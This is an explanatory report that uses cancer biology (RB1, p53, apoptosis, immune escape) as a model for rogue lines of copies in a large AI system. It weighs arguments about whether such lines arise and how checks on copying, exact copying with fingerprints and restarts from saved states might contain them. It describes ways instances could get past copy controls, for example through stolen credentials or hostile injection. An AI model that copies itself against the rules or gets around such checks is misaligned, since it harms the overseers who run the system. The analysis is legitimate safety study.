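# Cancer as a model for rogue copies inside a unified AI system

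## How a body controls its cells, and how a cancer escapes

Cancer is a disease in which one line of a body's own cells keeps multiplying when it should stop, takes space and nutrients from the cells around it, and often spreads to other organs. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it as a model for one way a very large AI system could fail. Such a system might be thousands or billions of running copies of one program, all working toward the same end, much as a body consists of copies of one cell. Some of these writers expect that a line of copies will sooner or later break away, multiply and harm the rest. Others answer that computers copy exactly, so a digital cancer could not start. Still others think breakaway copies will appear but the system can control them, though doing so has drawbacks. All three views depend on claims about how bodies control their cells and why that control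 sometimes fails.

### The body as a population

A human body grows by cell division from one fertilized egg to tens of trillions of cells that carry nearly the same genes. Cells keep dividing throughout life to replace those the body loses. The small intestine sheds about 10 billion cells a day and the blood-forming system about 100 billion, according to figures collected in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* (Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley, 2007).

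Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* that any replicating system makes occasional mistakes, so a cell can make errors each time it divides. Outside causes add to these mistakes, and their share varies widely by cancer. Ultraviolet light accounts for more than 80 percent of the mutations behind melanomas, while processes inside the cell account for more than 95 percent of those behind gliomas, a type of brain tumor.

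Natural selection occurs in any population whose members differ in how well they survive and reproduce, if they pass those differences on. Laplane and colleagues add that scarce resources strengthen the effect but are not required. Cells in a body meet these conditions because they divide and die, mutations make them differ, and daughter cells inherit the mutations. Biologists call this somatic evolution (from the Greek *soma*, body), meaning mutation and natural selection among the cells of one body during its life.

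A small growth advantage compounds. Suppose each cell in a tissue leaves, on average, one descendant per round of replacement, so the tissue stays the same size. If a mutation raises that average to 1.01 in one cell and its progeny, the mutant's line would average about 21,000 members after a thousand rounds, while an ordinary neighbor's line would average one. In real tissue, though, chance wipes out many new lines while they are still a handful of cells, and in a flat sheet of cells a faster divider may gain nothing until space opens up next to it. Most lines that gain such an advantage never become malignant. Greaves (2018), in *Nothing in cancer makes sense except…*, estimates that a malignant, spreading clone has around 10^11 cells, all descended from a single mutant, and takes anywhere from a few months to several decades to reach that size.

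The mutant can succeed without benefiting the body. Selection among cells favors those that divide and survive now, even if the body later dies and the cancer dies with it. By then, the cells that limited their own division have long since lost ground. Selection among whole animals works against cancer, because animals that fend it off long enough to breed leave more offspring. The body's defenses come from this selection among animals.

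Pepper and colleagues note that many of an animal's genes may serve only to restrain competition between cells, so a mutation that breaks one of them can give a cell an advantage over others without giving it a new ability. A random mutation is much more likely to break a gene than to improve it.

The literature often describes cancer cells as cheats. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as the breakdown of shared rules in a way that gives the cheating cell an advantage, and explicitly does not mean an evolved strategy. The word does not imply intention, which matters for the comparison with AI systems because whether they have intentions is an open question.

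Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether cancer is a real conflict between cell and body. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, argues that it is not, in the strict terms of his genetic theory. A tumor's cells leave no descendants in later generations of animals (barring the rare cancers that pass from one animal to another), so their success contributes little or nothing to natural selection overall. Okasha (2021), in *Cancer and the Levels of Selection*, calls arguments of this kind powerful but thinks the idea of conflict can survive them, because of the presumed link between cancer and the way multicellular life first evolved. The disagreement has limited bearing on the comparison with AI, because both accept that lines of cells compete inside a living body and that some of them win, and this can kill the body whether or not it counts as conflict.

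*Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, which criticizes the whole somatic-selection picture, raises a more awkward doubt. It argues that even if cooperation between cells arose through selection at several levels, the cells of a present-day body need not turn back easily into a competing population. Pepper and colleagues' own work suggests that a good deal depends on how the tissue is laid out. Most tissues that renew themselves do so in stages. A small stock of rarely dividing stem cells supplies intermediate cells, which divide a few times and move one stage on with each division. The last stage consists of finished cells that cannot divide and soon drop off.

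Pepper and colleagues simulated such a tissue, and a simpler one in which every cell just replaces itself, and put mutants into both. In the simple tissue, mutants that divided even moderately faster often took over, meaning they passed 90 percent of all cells. In the staged tissue, a mutation in a stem cell sometimes took over, but one in an intermediate cell never did, however large its advantage, because all the cell's descendants eventually left the tissue. Each extra stage roughly halved the risk that the tissue's average division rate would double, except that a tissue with two stages did worse than one with a single stage because its stem cells had to divide more often. A mutation that disrupted the staging could create a new self-renewing population where somatic evolution could happen. The model is simplified and does not reproduce any particular organ, but the idea that a faulty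 copy is dangerous only if it can have a long line of descendants carries over well to AI systems.

### Genes that halt division

In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, the cooperation scientist Athena Aktipis describes a cell as needing "permission" from its neighbors to divide, which arrives as growth signals. One gene that makes a cell wait for these signals is RB1, a tumor-suppressor gene. Such genes normally stop damaged or surplus cells from dividing.

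Its protein, pRB, binds to a family of proteins called E2Fs, which switch on the genes a cell needs for copying its DNA. While pRB is attached, those genes stay off. Growth signals activate enzymes called cyclin-dependent kinases, which attach phosphate groups to pRB and loosen its hold. The freed E2Fs then switch on the genes for copying DNA, along with the gene for cyclin E, a protein that makes the kinases more active, so more pRB releases its E2Fs. *The retinoblastoma family of proteins and their regulatory functions* (Henley and Dick, 2012) describes how this loop drives the cell irreversibly into copying its DNA.

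A cell can get past this check by losing pRB. That takes mutations in both copies of its gene, RB1, one inherited from each parent, as *Exploring the Genetic Orchestra of Cancer* explains for retinoblastoma, a rare eye cancer of infants and young children. Without pRB, the cell no longer needs the signal. Small cell lung cancer also loses RB1. According to Henley and Dick, most other cancers probably keep the gene intact and break the controls above it, so that the kinases stay active and pRB stays inactive. Some viruses, including human papilloma virus, make a protein that disables pRB, so a cell can escape the check even when RB1 is intact.

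The gene TP53 encodes p53, a protein that responds to damage. Healthy cells contain little p53 because another protein marks it for destruction as fast as the cell makes it. Broken DNA, lack of oxygen and several other kinds of stress let p53 build up. If the damage is slight, p53 turns on a gene called p21, whose product blocks the kinases that would otherwise release pRB. This pause gives the cell time for repairs. A cell that loses p53 goes on copying damaged DNA without pausing. *TP53 Mutation in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* reports that p53 is inactivated in about half of all cancers, through mutations in TP53 itself or in genes whose products interact with it.

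### Apoptosis

A cell that cannot repair its damage destroys itself through apoptosis, or programmed cell death. Embryos also use apoptosis to shape their organs, and adults use it to clear away cells they no longer need. *A Comprehensive Review of Nanotechnological Innovations in Cancer* describes one way it starts. When damage is heavy and irreparable, p53 turns on the genes BAX, PUMA and NOXA, whose products trigger the cell's death. This removes a potentially cancerous cell before it can multiply.

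To get past this check, a cell has to lose either the alarm or the machinery that the alarm sets off. Losing p53 removes both the alarm and the pause on division. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, and it probably largely explains why TP53 mutations are so common in tumors. Laplane and colleagues point out that while TP53 is intact, many mutations kill the cell that acquires them by triggering apoptosis. Without TP53, the cell can survive these mutations, and its genome may become very unstable.

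### Immune surveillance

RB1, TP53 and the apoptosis genes are all inside the cell they restrain, where that cell's own mutations can break them. Immune surveillance is an outside control, in which the immune system detects and kills abnormal cells. Most cells use surface molecules called MHC to display fragments of the proteins they are making. Killer T cells, a kind of white blood cell, move through the tissues checking these fragments, and kill a cell when they recognize an abnormal fragment on it.

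*Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) lists the main ways tumor cells escape the immune system. They reduce the number of MHC molecules on their surface, and so show less evidence that they are abnormal, release substances that weaken the immune response, or come to resemble the harmless supporting cells around them. Some tumors also send signals that switch immune cells off, and checkpoint inhibitor drugs work by blocking those signals. The discussion of spread covers the evidence on how often the immune system catches a tumor early.

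Hanahan, in *Updated hallmarks of cancer guide treatment development*, lists eight abilities that human cells acquire on the way to forming a malignant tumor. They include evading growth suppressors, resisting cell death, avoiding immune destruction, dividing without limit, obtaining a blood supply and invading other tissue. A cell usually needs several mutations to acquire all eight, and the number of mutations varies from one cancer to another.

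### Instances, weights and a single goal

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto computer chips and runs them. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands of instances can run at once on identical weights. A saved state is a stored version of an AI from which new instances can start. It contains the weights and may also contain notes or memories that the AI has built up in use.

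In the simplest case of many instances under one goal, one authority runs ten thousand instances of the same model and gives each a share of one large job. The instances share their weights and purpose, but each reasons separately, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. It gets information about the others' work only from the messages and files that reach it. The common goal can come from the weights, in which case every exact copy has it, or from the instructions, in which case the instances share it only to the extent that their instructions agree.

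The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. An AI could be a singleton, but so could a world republic or a world dictatorship. A singleton need not be uniform inside, and Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine in this position might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, which would supply the variation that selection works on.

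By Bostrom's definition, a system that could not stop a threatening line of its own copies would not be a singleton, so the open question is whether an AI made of very many copies could become a singleton and stay one. Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it prevent internal challenges. A body has many defenses of its own, but cancers still evade them. The question also arises on a smaller scale for any company that runs a great many instances at once.

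The two sides line up roughly as follows.

| In a body | In an AI system | Where the match is already loose |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Instance | A cell carries its own genome and machinery. An instance runs on shared chips, and many instances may read one stored set of weights. |
| Genome | Weights | Cells copy their genes with occasional errors, while a computer can copy weights exactly and verify the copy. Instructions and notes also steer an instance, and they lie outside the weights. |
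| Cell division | Starting a copy | A cell divides itself. Separate software usually starts an instance, and starts it from a stored file. |
| Stem cell | Saved state | A stem cell is alive and gathers mutations. A file stays as it is until something rewrites it. |
| Nutrients and space | Computing power | A tumor grows blood vessels toward itself. An instance needs accounts, permissions or a security hole. |
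| Body | Whole system | A body's death ends its cancer. A line of AI copies could in principle go on running on somebody else's machines. |

The row on copying probably matters most. When a cell divides, its daughters inherit its faults and pass them on when they divide. If every software instance starts from the same saved state, a fault that develops in one running instance ends when that instance stops, much as a mutation in one of Pepper's intermediate cells is lost when the cell leaves the tissue. Later copies inherit the fault only if something the instance has changed becomes part of what they start from. Whether that happens in practice is one of the main points in dispute.

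The checks on cells have counterparts in an AI system, which could refuse to start a new instance without authorization, shut down an instance that fails an integrity test, and assign some instances to inspect the rest. Its designers can put the rule on starting copies in separate software that the instances cannot alter, whereas a cell carries RB1 inside it. This is an advantage over biology as long as the separation holds, but a capable instance might find a way around it, which no cell can plan to do.

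Moreddu and Levin think the comparison fails for present-day machines. On their account, cancer happens when cells disconnect from the electrical and chemical network that ties them into a tissue, and revert to the narrow goals of their single-celled ancestors. They say robots and computers cannot fail this way because their intelligence exists at only one level and rests on passive parts that have "no significant agendas of their own". That seems right for a processor or a memory chip, but it is much less clear for a system whose parts are instances that can each plan and act by themselves. The optimists and pessimists disagree about whether such parts would ever come to have agendas different from that of the whole, so neither side can assume an answer.

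### Two ways of using the comparison

People compare AI with cancer in two quite different senses, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

One version of the cancer analogy treats the whole AI as the tumor and humanity as the body. Normal cells limit their growth and die when signaled to. A cell that escapes these controls outgrows its neighbors and uses up the resources they need, and proponents argue that a superintelligent AI free of human limits would do the same to people. They can also take some comfort in biology, because large bodies of cooperating cells spread across the earth despite cancer, and they hope that better cooperation among humans could achieve what others want from a superintelligence. This version doesn't depend on the AI having many copies, or on its copies differing from one another.

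In the other use, the AI system is the body, and the tumor is a rogue lineage inside it, meaning a line of copies descended from one ancestor that copies itself or takes resources against the rules of the whole. The central concerns here are the number of copies, the accuracy of copying, the checks on each copy, and whether a larger population runs a larger risk. The two uses can even favor opposite outcomes, because a powerful AI that never suffered from rogue copies would be a greater threat to humanity than one that did. From here on, this report covers the second use.

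## The case that a large AI population will produce rogue lineages

People who expect a large AI system to develop its own cancers usually argue as follows. The system runs a great many instances and keeps starting more. The instances come to differ, and a few of the differences affect how an instance copies itself. There are checks on copying, but none is perfect, and the system runs for a very long time, so some instance will eventually copy itself against the rules without getting caught. Its copies will inherit whatever let it do so, and this rogue lineage will spread at the expense of the other instances.

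Proponents think rogue lineages would arise even if the builders had given the system exactly the goal they wanted and no instance started out hostile. This worry is separate from the more familiar one that an AI might have bad goals from the outset.

### From copying to a spreading line

The premise about copying is the least controversial. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a mathematical treatment of populations of self-copying agents, gives the example of a coding agent that may copy itself to work on parts of a large task in parallel. An instance's lineage can also grow without the instance copying itself. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models each instance as an organism, and the revenue and attention it brings in can lead to further instances. A type that earns more could become more common this way without breaking any rule.

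The claim that instances come to differ is also plausible, at least for instances that keep some record of their work. Cadotte's coding agents inherit their parent's instructions and working notes, and can revise both. Carl Shulman discusses a similar concern about emulations (software copies of human minds), whose values might change as they go through different experiences. His remedy is for the copies to consent to deletion after a limited time. Deleting a copy removes changes that exist only inside it, but not changes it has already written into notes that its successors will read.

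The blogger bturtel writes in *Darwin's LLMs* that a one-in-a-million mutation "only needs to escape once". With three million independent tries, the chance of at least one such mutation is about 95 percent. Instances with the same weights and similar instructions are hardly independent, though. If one handles a situation safely, most others probably will too, and if one fails, a great many may fail together.

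Some people who support the premise about time draw the opposite conclusion from it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can) could competently pursue a fixed set of goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. It lists as a rival possibility that Darwinian pressures will push intelligent life toward maximal reproduction. Both outcomes involve a very long future but differ on whether a system can hold its goals steady throughout.

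The number of rogue copies can grow even if monitoring removes them faster than they multiply. Suppose that, under monitoring, each rogue copy leaves half a successor on average. Each rogue line then totals two copies on average, including the first, and dies out. Suppose also that the authorized population doubles every generation and that one in a million of its members founds a rogue line. By the time there are a billion authorized copies, about a thousand rogue lines start in each generation, and about 1,300 rogue copies are running. A generation later, there are twice as many rogue copies. Cadotte proves more generally that the expected number of unauthorized copies can grow without limit even when every unauthorized line is certain to die out, because an expanding authorized population keeps producing new lines.

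Safeguards can also fail in combination. Cadotte shows that two lines that would each shrink alone can grow exponentially if each raises the other's rate of copying. Switching between two sets of rules can also cause growth, even if either set alone would wipe out the population. Suppose there are two types of copy, A and B. Under one set of rules, each A produces two Bs and Bs can't copy. Under the other, each B produces two As and As can't copy. Either set alone ends the population within two generations. But if the operator alternates them, a population that starts with As under the rules that let As copy will double every generation. An operator who tested each set separately would have judged both safe. These proofs are about idealized populations, and Cadotte says it is uncertain when AI populations will begin to evolve on their own.

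### "Thought cancer" in swarms of robots

One proponent of the argument calls the failure "thought cancer" and expects it in swarms of humanoid robots. The swarms would build dams, power plants and data centers, and since they could build almost anything, they could also build more robots. The proponent conjectures that some robots will inevitably break from the swarm's common goal in a way its defenses fail to detect, and that if they can also replicate, they will eventually starve the rest of resources. This could come about by four routes:

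- Unusual inputs. A robot meets a situation far outside anything it was prepared for, and the reasoning that follows corrupts its goal. Most such cases would be harmless, but at some point a corrupted robot might be able to change its neighbors' goals as well.
- Corrupted blueprints. An error gets into the plan that robots use to build other robots, and the new robots bypass the safety mechanisms.
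- Long-running processes. A robot that nobody resets goes on reasoning for so long that it ends up with a different goal.
- Hostile injection. People or rival systems feed the robots prompts that turn them against the swarm. The proponent thinks this is probably a special case of unusual inputs.

Corrupted blueprints come closest to cancer, because every robot built from the faulty plan has the fault and passes it to the robots it builds from that plan. A goal that passes from neighbor to neighbor behaves more like an infection. Faults in long-running processes are the easiest to deal with, since a reset removes them unless the robot has already passed them on. Hostile injection, unlike the others, is deliberate. Mutations are random, but an attacker can search for the one input that gets past every check, so estimates based on random error could be far too low.

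The proponent's main evidence that no defense will hold is cancer itself. Immune systems have been evolving for more than 200 million years, and cancer still kills about 10 million people a year, roughly 15 percent of all deaths. This shows that cancer is hard to eliminate, but it is weaker evidence that eliminating it is impossible. Natural selection does little against cancers that arise after animals have reproduced, so there has never been much evolutionary pressure to bring the risk to zero. The designers of an AI system might face more pressure to do so.

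### One broken brake

The idea that any population of copies will undergo selection is older than today's AI. The technologist Perry Metzger argued that escaping Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", since there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, quoted him in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) and replied that selection strong enough to build anything complex needs much more than these two conditions.

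In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI, arguing that selection may favor systems whose success at reproducing conflicts with human interests. In his account, the pressure comes largely from competition between companies and between militaries, and he allowed that worldwide coordination could prevent it. A singleton would have no such rivals, so his argument would apply within it only if its own instances competed with one another.

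Nick Bostrom made probably the best reply to Yudkowsky in a comment under the 2007 post. He accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex new structures to evolve, but pointed out that a dangerous result may not require such structures. He imagined a population of tiny self-replicating robots "built unwisely", so that each keeps replicating until a separate braking circuit shuts it off. If a mutation in one robot's code leaves its offspring without a working brake, they and their descendants keep replicating, and a single step of selection is enough for the line to grow exponentially.

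This is much faster than ordinary evolution. By Yudkowsky's own figures, a new mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of ever taking over its population, and needs 768 generations to do it. The robot without a brake has neighbors that have stopped replicating. If its descendants all survive and double each generation, there are about a billion of them after 30 generations. The robot needed no new ability, since it could already replicate. It only lost the part that made it stop, and random damage easily causes that kind of loss.

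Bostrom gave a second example that needs no mutation. Suppose colonizers are spreading through space and a very few of them burn through the shared resources to travel faster. Selection could eventually make this kind dominate the frontier, even though it was there from the start and never became more complex. The AI equivalent would be an instance that had a slightly different attitude to the copying rules from the first day, and that nobody noticed because it was one among billions.

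In a software version of the broken brake, each instance might be allowed to start helpers until the total reaches a limit, which is written as a line in the notes it hands to them. If one instance drops that line while summarizing its notes to save space, its helpers never see the limit, and neither do the helpers they start.

How much this should worry a designer depends on what happens when the part fails. In Bostrom's robots, replication is the default and the brake interrupts it, so a broken brake means more copies. The gene RB1 is the same kind of brake in cells. If every new copy instead needs fresh permission from separate software, an instance that loses its part of the permission process can't copy at all. A rogue instance would then have to gain something, such as a stolen credential or a way around the software. Bostrom's example is therefore a strong argument against systems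 that copy by default, but a much weaker one against systems that stop copying when something breaks. Real systems may well mix the two, and their operators may not know which parts are which.

### Does enough time make it certain?

Many versions of the argument conclude that a rogue lineage is inevitable given enough time. This is correct if the chance of failure stays the same in every period. With a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 100 years without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 years it is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps shrinking toward zero.

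If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of never failing is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

where p₁ is the risk in year 1, p₂ the risk in year 2 given no failure so far, and so on. Provided no single year's risk is 100 percent, this product stays above zero whenever the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and falls to zero when they don't. The table applies this to three imaginary systems that all start with a risk of 1 percent in the first year. It gives the chance that at least one failure has happened by each date.

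| Risk in year t | After 100 years | After a million years | After a trillion years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63% | practically certain | practically certain | certain |
| 1 percent divided by t | 5% | 13% | 25% | certain |
| 1 percent divided by t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The bottom row refutes the general claim, because that system has some risk in every year of its existence and yet will probably never fail. In the middle row, failure is inevitable in the strict sense, but there is still a 75 percent chance that it hasn't happened after a trillion years. Calling failure inevitable is therefore not very informative without a date.

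*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) works out this mathematics for a related problem, in which something protects itself from destruction by keeping copies in different places and replacing any that it loses. If each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies' fates are independent, the chance of losing all N in the same period is μ^N. With a fixed number of copies, total loss is certain eventually. It is no longer certain if the number of copies grows over time, even if it grows only logarithmically. For example, if each copy has a 1 in 10 chance of destruction per period, a schedule that reaches only 12 copies by the millionth period is enough.

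In their problem, copies provide protection, but in the rogue-lineage problem each extra copy is another chance for something to go wrong. The same arithmetic applies if we count independent checks instead of copies. If each check misses a given fault one time in ten, all 12 checks would miss it one time in a trillion, so a system could keep its risk falling by adding checks now and then.

That depends heavily on the checks being independent, which Sandberg and Armstrong call a very hard problem in practice for their copies. They expect common-cause failures to be the dominant risk, including faults in the system that finds and replaces lost copies. Some pessimists about AI similarly argue that whatever controls the instances needs its own controller, and so on without end. For backups, Sandberg and Armstrong propose several independent management systems and a higher-level system that replaces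 faulty ones, in a tree whose height grows very slowly. They concede that outside threats common to all the copies would still limit the scheme, because surviving forever is impossible if such a risk never falls toward zero.

Anyone who defends strict inevitability has to show that the yearly risks never fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A minimum yearly risk above zero would be enough, though the middle row of the table shows that failure can be certain without one. There may well be a minimum, but its size matters much more than whether it exists. If it were one in a trillion per year, the chance of a failure from that source over a million years would be about one in a million.

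A better reply for the pessimists is that the risk may not fall at all, because the system keeps growing. Cadotte's condition for unauthorized copies has the same form as the condition on the yearly risks. The expected lifetime total of unauthorized copies stays finite only if the expected numbers of new ones in each generation add up to a finite sum. A system that doubles its instances every year would therefore have to cut the risk per instance by more than half every year. No system can double forever. Sandberg and Armstrong note that copies need material and can reach only what lies inside a sphere that expands no faster than light, so their number can grow no faster than the cube of time. Even at that pace, the risk per instance would have to fall faster than one over the fourth power of time, which would be hard for any safety program to achieve.

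The proponent of "thought cancer" thinks engineers probably can't prevent it forever, but could perhaps prevent it for long enough for most practical purposes.

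## The case that exact copying prevents them

The pessimists' argument requires copies that differ from one another and pass on their differences. But computers can copy a file without error and verify the copy, and some writers conclude that natural selection would have almost no variation to act on in a population of digital copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in a 2007 reply to Perry Metzger. He was writing about nanodevices, self-replicating machines built atom by atom, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI instances.

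### Price's equation

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky asked how much selection pressure Metzger's two conditions would really create, and answered with an equation that George Price published in 1970. The full version, which *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) sets out, has two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is any characteristic of an individual that we can put a number on. It could be height, or a fault that counts as 1 if the individual has it and 0 if it doesn't.
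- Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next.
- w is an individual's relative fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves divided by the population's average.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the characteristic. To find it, multiply each individual's distance from the average fitness by its distance from the average characteristic, then average the results. This term is the effect of selection.
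- Δz is the difference between an individual's offspring, on average, and the individual itself.
- E(w Δz) is the average of that difference, counting each individual in proportion to its offspring. This term is the effect of changes between parent and offspring.

Suppose one of four instances has a fault that makes it start two copies while the others start one each, and the copies then replace their parents. The average is 1.25 copies, so the faulty instance has a relative fitness of 1.6 and the others have 0.8. The covariance is 0.15, and the faulty share rises from 25 percent to 40 percent. If the faulty instance's two copies come from a clean file instead, the covariance is still 0.15, but the second term is −0.40 because a faulty parent has clean offspring, and the faulty share drops to zero.

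If every instance starts from one file and every copy is exact, the average can't change, because both terms of the Price equation are zero. No instance differs from the average, so there is no covariance, and no copy differs from its parent.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require perfect copying, because covariance shrinks with the differences between copies, though correlation doesn't. For example, if A takes the values 1 to 9 while B rises in step from 50.0001 to 50.0009, the correlation is perfect but the covariance is only about 0.0007. If B also ran from 1 to 9, the covariance would be about 6.7.

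His example is a nanodevice that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. A fault happens to save one device a carbon atom, so it and its descendants copy themselves every 999.99999 seconds. They gain one extra doubling in 100 million generations, an advantage of about 7 parts in a billion per generation. Selection works fastest when half of the population has the fault, and even then the faulty devices' share grows by less than two billionths per generation. At the same point, an advantage of 3 percent would add about 0.7 percentage points per generation, over four million times as much.

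The devices would also run out of material long before the difference mattered. If a single device and its copies doubled every 1,000 seconds, they would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe after 266 generations, or about three days. By then the faster line would be ahead by two parts in a million. Any further selection would have to wait for devices to die and free up resources. Yudkowsky thought that nanodevices which had consumed the whole Earth might not complete one more generation before the Sun died.

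### What selection needs

Yudkowsky lists the conditions that selection needs to build complex adaptations. The right-hand column below lists ways the operator of a large AI system might keep each one from being met.

| Condition | A way to deny it |
|---|---|
| Things that replicate | Let only separate software start instances |
| Substantial differences in characteristics | Start every instance from the same file |
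| Substantial differences in reproduction | Fix the number of copies that each instance may request |
| A lasting correlation between the two | Hand out copies by schedule, whatever an instance has done |
| Accurate inheritance over many generations | Copy from the original file, never from a running instance |
| Frequent births of a large part of the breeding population | Hard to deny, since operators start and stop instances all the time |

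All of this also has to remain true over many generations. Yudkowsky argues that corporations don't pass on their traits faithfully enough. They compete, die and sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its top officers, who can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build on only about four generations of change.

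An operator who starts with one good file and copies it exactly gets a population that can't evolve. But selection also depends on accurate inheritance, which exact copying supplies. If a rogue instance gets the means to copy its own files, exact copying preserves whatever made it rogue in every descendant. Sloppy copying might even be safer then, because a line can lose its inherited information when copying errors build up faster than selection removes them. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this process, which biologists call mutational meltdown.

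The list is also strict, since a line that has only lost its brake, as in Bostrom's reply, needs just one step of selection to spread.

### Checked copying

Files do get damaged. Disks fail, networks garble transfers, and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in memory. Operators can catch the damage in four steps:

1. When they approve a file, they run it through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint.
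2. They store the fingerprint somewhere that running instances can't alter.
3. Before a new instance starts, separate software calculates the fingerprint of the copy it is about to load.
4. If the two fingerprints match, the software loads the copy. If they differ, it discards the copy and fetches another.

A 256-bit fingerprint has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Random damage gives a file what is in effect a random fingerprint, so a damaged file passes the fingerprint check about once in 10^77 tries. If computers had produced a billion billion damaged copies every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any had passed would be less than 1 in 10^41.

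Yudkowsky puts the error rate of DNA at 10^-8 per base (one letter of the genetic code) per generation. A set of human genes has about three billion bases, so a parent passes on roughly 30 new errors. Boudry and Friederich quote a lower figure of 10^-10 or less in *The Selfish Machine?*, but that is for a single round of copying, and a human generation includes many rounds. Even at 10^-10, a dividing body cell, which has two sets of genes, would make at least one error in about 45 percent of its divisions. These figures count errors per letter, while the fingerprint figure counts missed errors per damaged file, so we can't compare them directly. But for a file as long as the genome, copying at DNA's error rates would often introduce errors, while copying with fingerprint checks would in practice leave none.

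The engineer Alex Ellery and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben explain in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that when a cell checks its copied DNA, repair enzymes use the opposite strand as their reference. But once an error is in both strands, the cell usually has no intact original to check against. A computer system can compare every copy, in any generation, with the fingerprint of the original, so errors don't build up.

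The check establishes only that a copy matches the original. If the original has an unnoticed flaw, every instance will have it, which is a common-cause failure. The checking software can also break. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why nanodevices would need full encryption when a quick check like this one would catch accidental changes. Another reader guessed that a device with a damaged checker might keep working and copying itself, whereas a device with damaged decryption couldn't read its own instructions.

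The safety guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, drew up in 1999 and 2000 say that a device carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint (reproduced in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). Under an equivalent rule for AI, a damaged set of weights would turn into noise, and the instance wouldn't work at all. One commenter doubted that designers would keep such a safeguard, because decryption takes effort and a device with an encrypted blueprint can't adapt to new threats. These drawbacks are serious for devices that compete with less careful designs, but they matter less inside a singleton, which has no rivals.

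### Fresh copies from a saved state

An AI instance can change as it works, even if the file it runs from has been checked. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how to keep such changes from lasting. The paper is about emulations, but the procedure would suit any AI that operators can save and restart. The operators save an emulation in a particular state, then examine its loyalties by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations and by inspecting the software directly. Every later copy of that state starts with the motives they tested. The operators delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one before its values can drift.

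This is the second case in the four-instance example, where the faulty instance's successors come from a clean file. The fault might help an instance do more work or get more successors, but it would not change what those successors are like.

Operators might adopt the scheme for profit alone. People work much better at some times than at others, so a company could save an emulation at its peak and start a copy from that state for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. He also suggests that countries that distrust each other could police a treaty with joint teams of copies. If the teams regularly returned to their saved states, neither country would need to fear inspectors using what they had learned against it.

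Longer jobs are harder to fit into this scheme. Shulman proposes saving a copy's state once it has learned what the job requires, and making further copies from that. But the new state would include anything else that changed while the copy was learning, so the operators would have to repeat the tests on it. He also imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers to build the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Such a population would evolve, because it would have variation, inheritance and very rapid turnover, although the operators would choose which copies shaped the next generation.

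*Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that the scheme's drawbacks are too great. Copies working on different tasks adapt differently, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. Using a single mind for everything would slow innovation, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If the specialists persist, their values may diverge too, which brings back the original problem, and finding and removing the differences could take substantial resources.

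Shulman later wrote AGI and Lock-in (2022) with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. Their argument that goals could stay fixed for so long is simplest for an AI that stores its goals in a file separate from the rest of its thinking. The AI could learn freely while spare copies and error correction kept the file intact. The reply on Overcoming Bias expresses doubt that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a large mind. In current models, any goals seem to be spread through the same weights as everything else, so nobody can lock the goals while leaving the rest free to change.

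### Breeding and blind selection

In reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that selection among copies doesn't have to favor the ones that are best at copying themselves. They accept that AI systems may meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but those conditions are the same whether nature or a person does the selecting. In the wild, selection usually favors selfishness, but dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds because they rarely let dogs that attack people reproduce.

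An operator who chooses which instances get copied sets their fitness, w, in Price's equation. If the operator reliably deletes every instance that breaks the copying rules before it has any successors, rule-breaking has a negative covariance with fitness and can't spread. The deleted instances also add nothing to the equation's second term, which weights changes during transmission by fitness. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals that would pass on a badly distorted trait if they had offspring. They have none, so the distortion doesn't affect the next generation.

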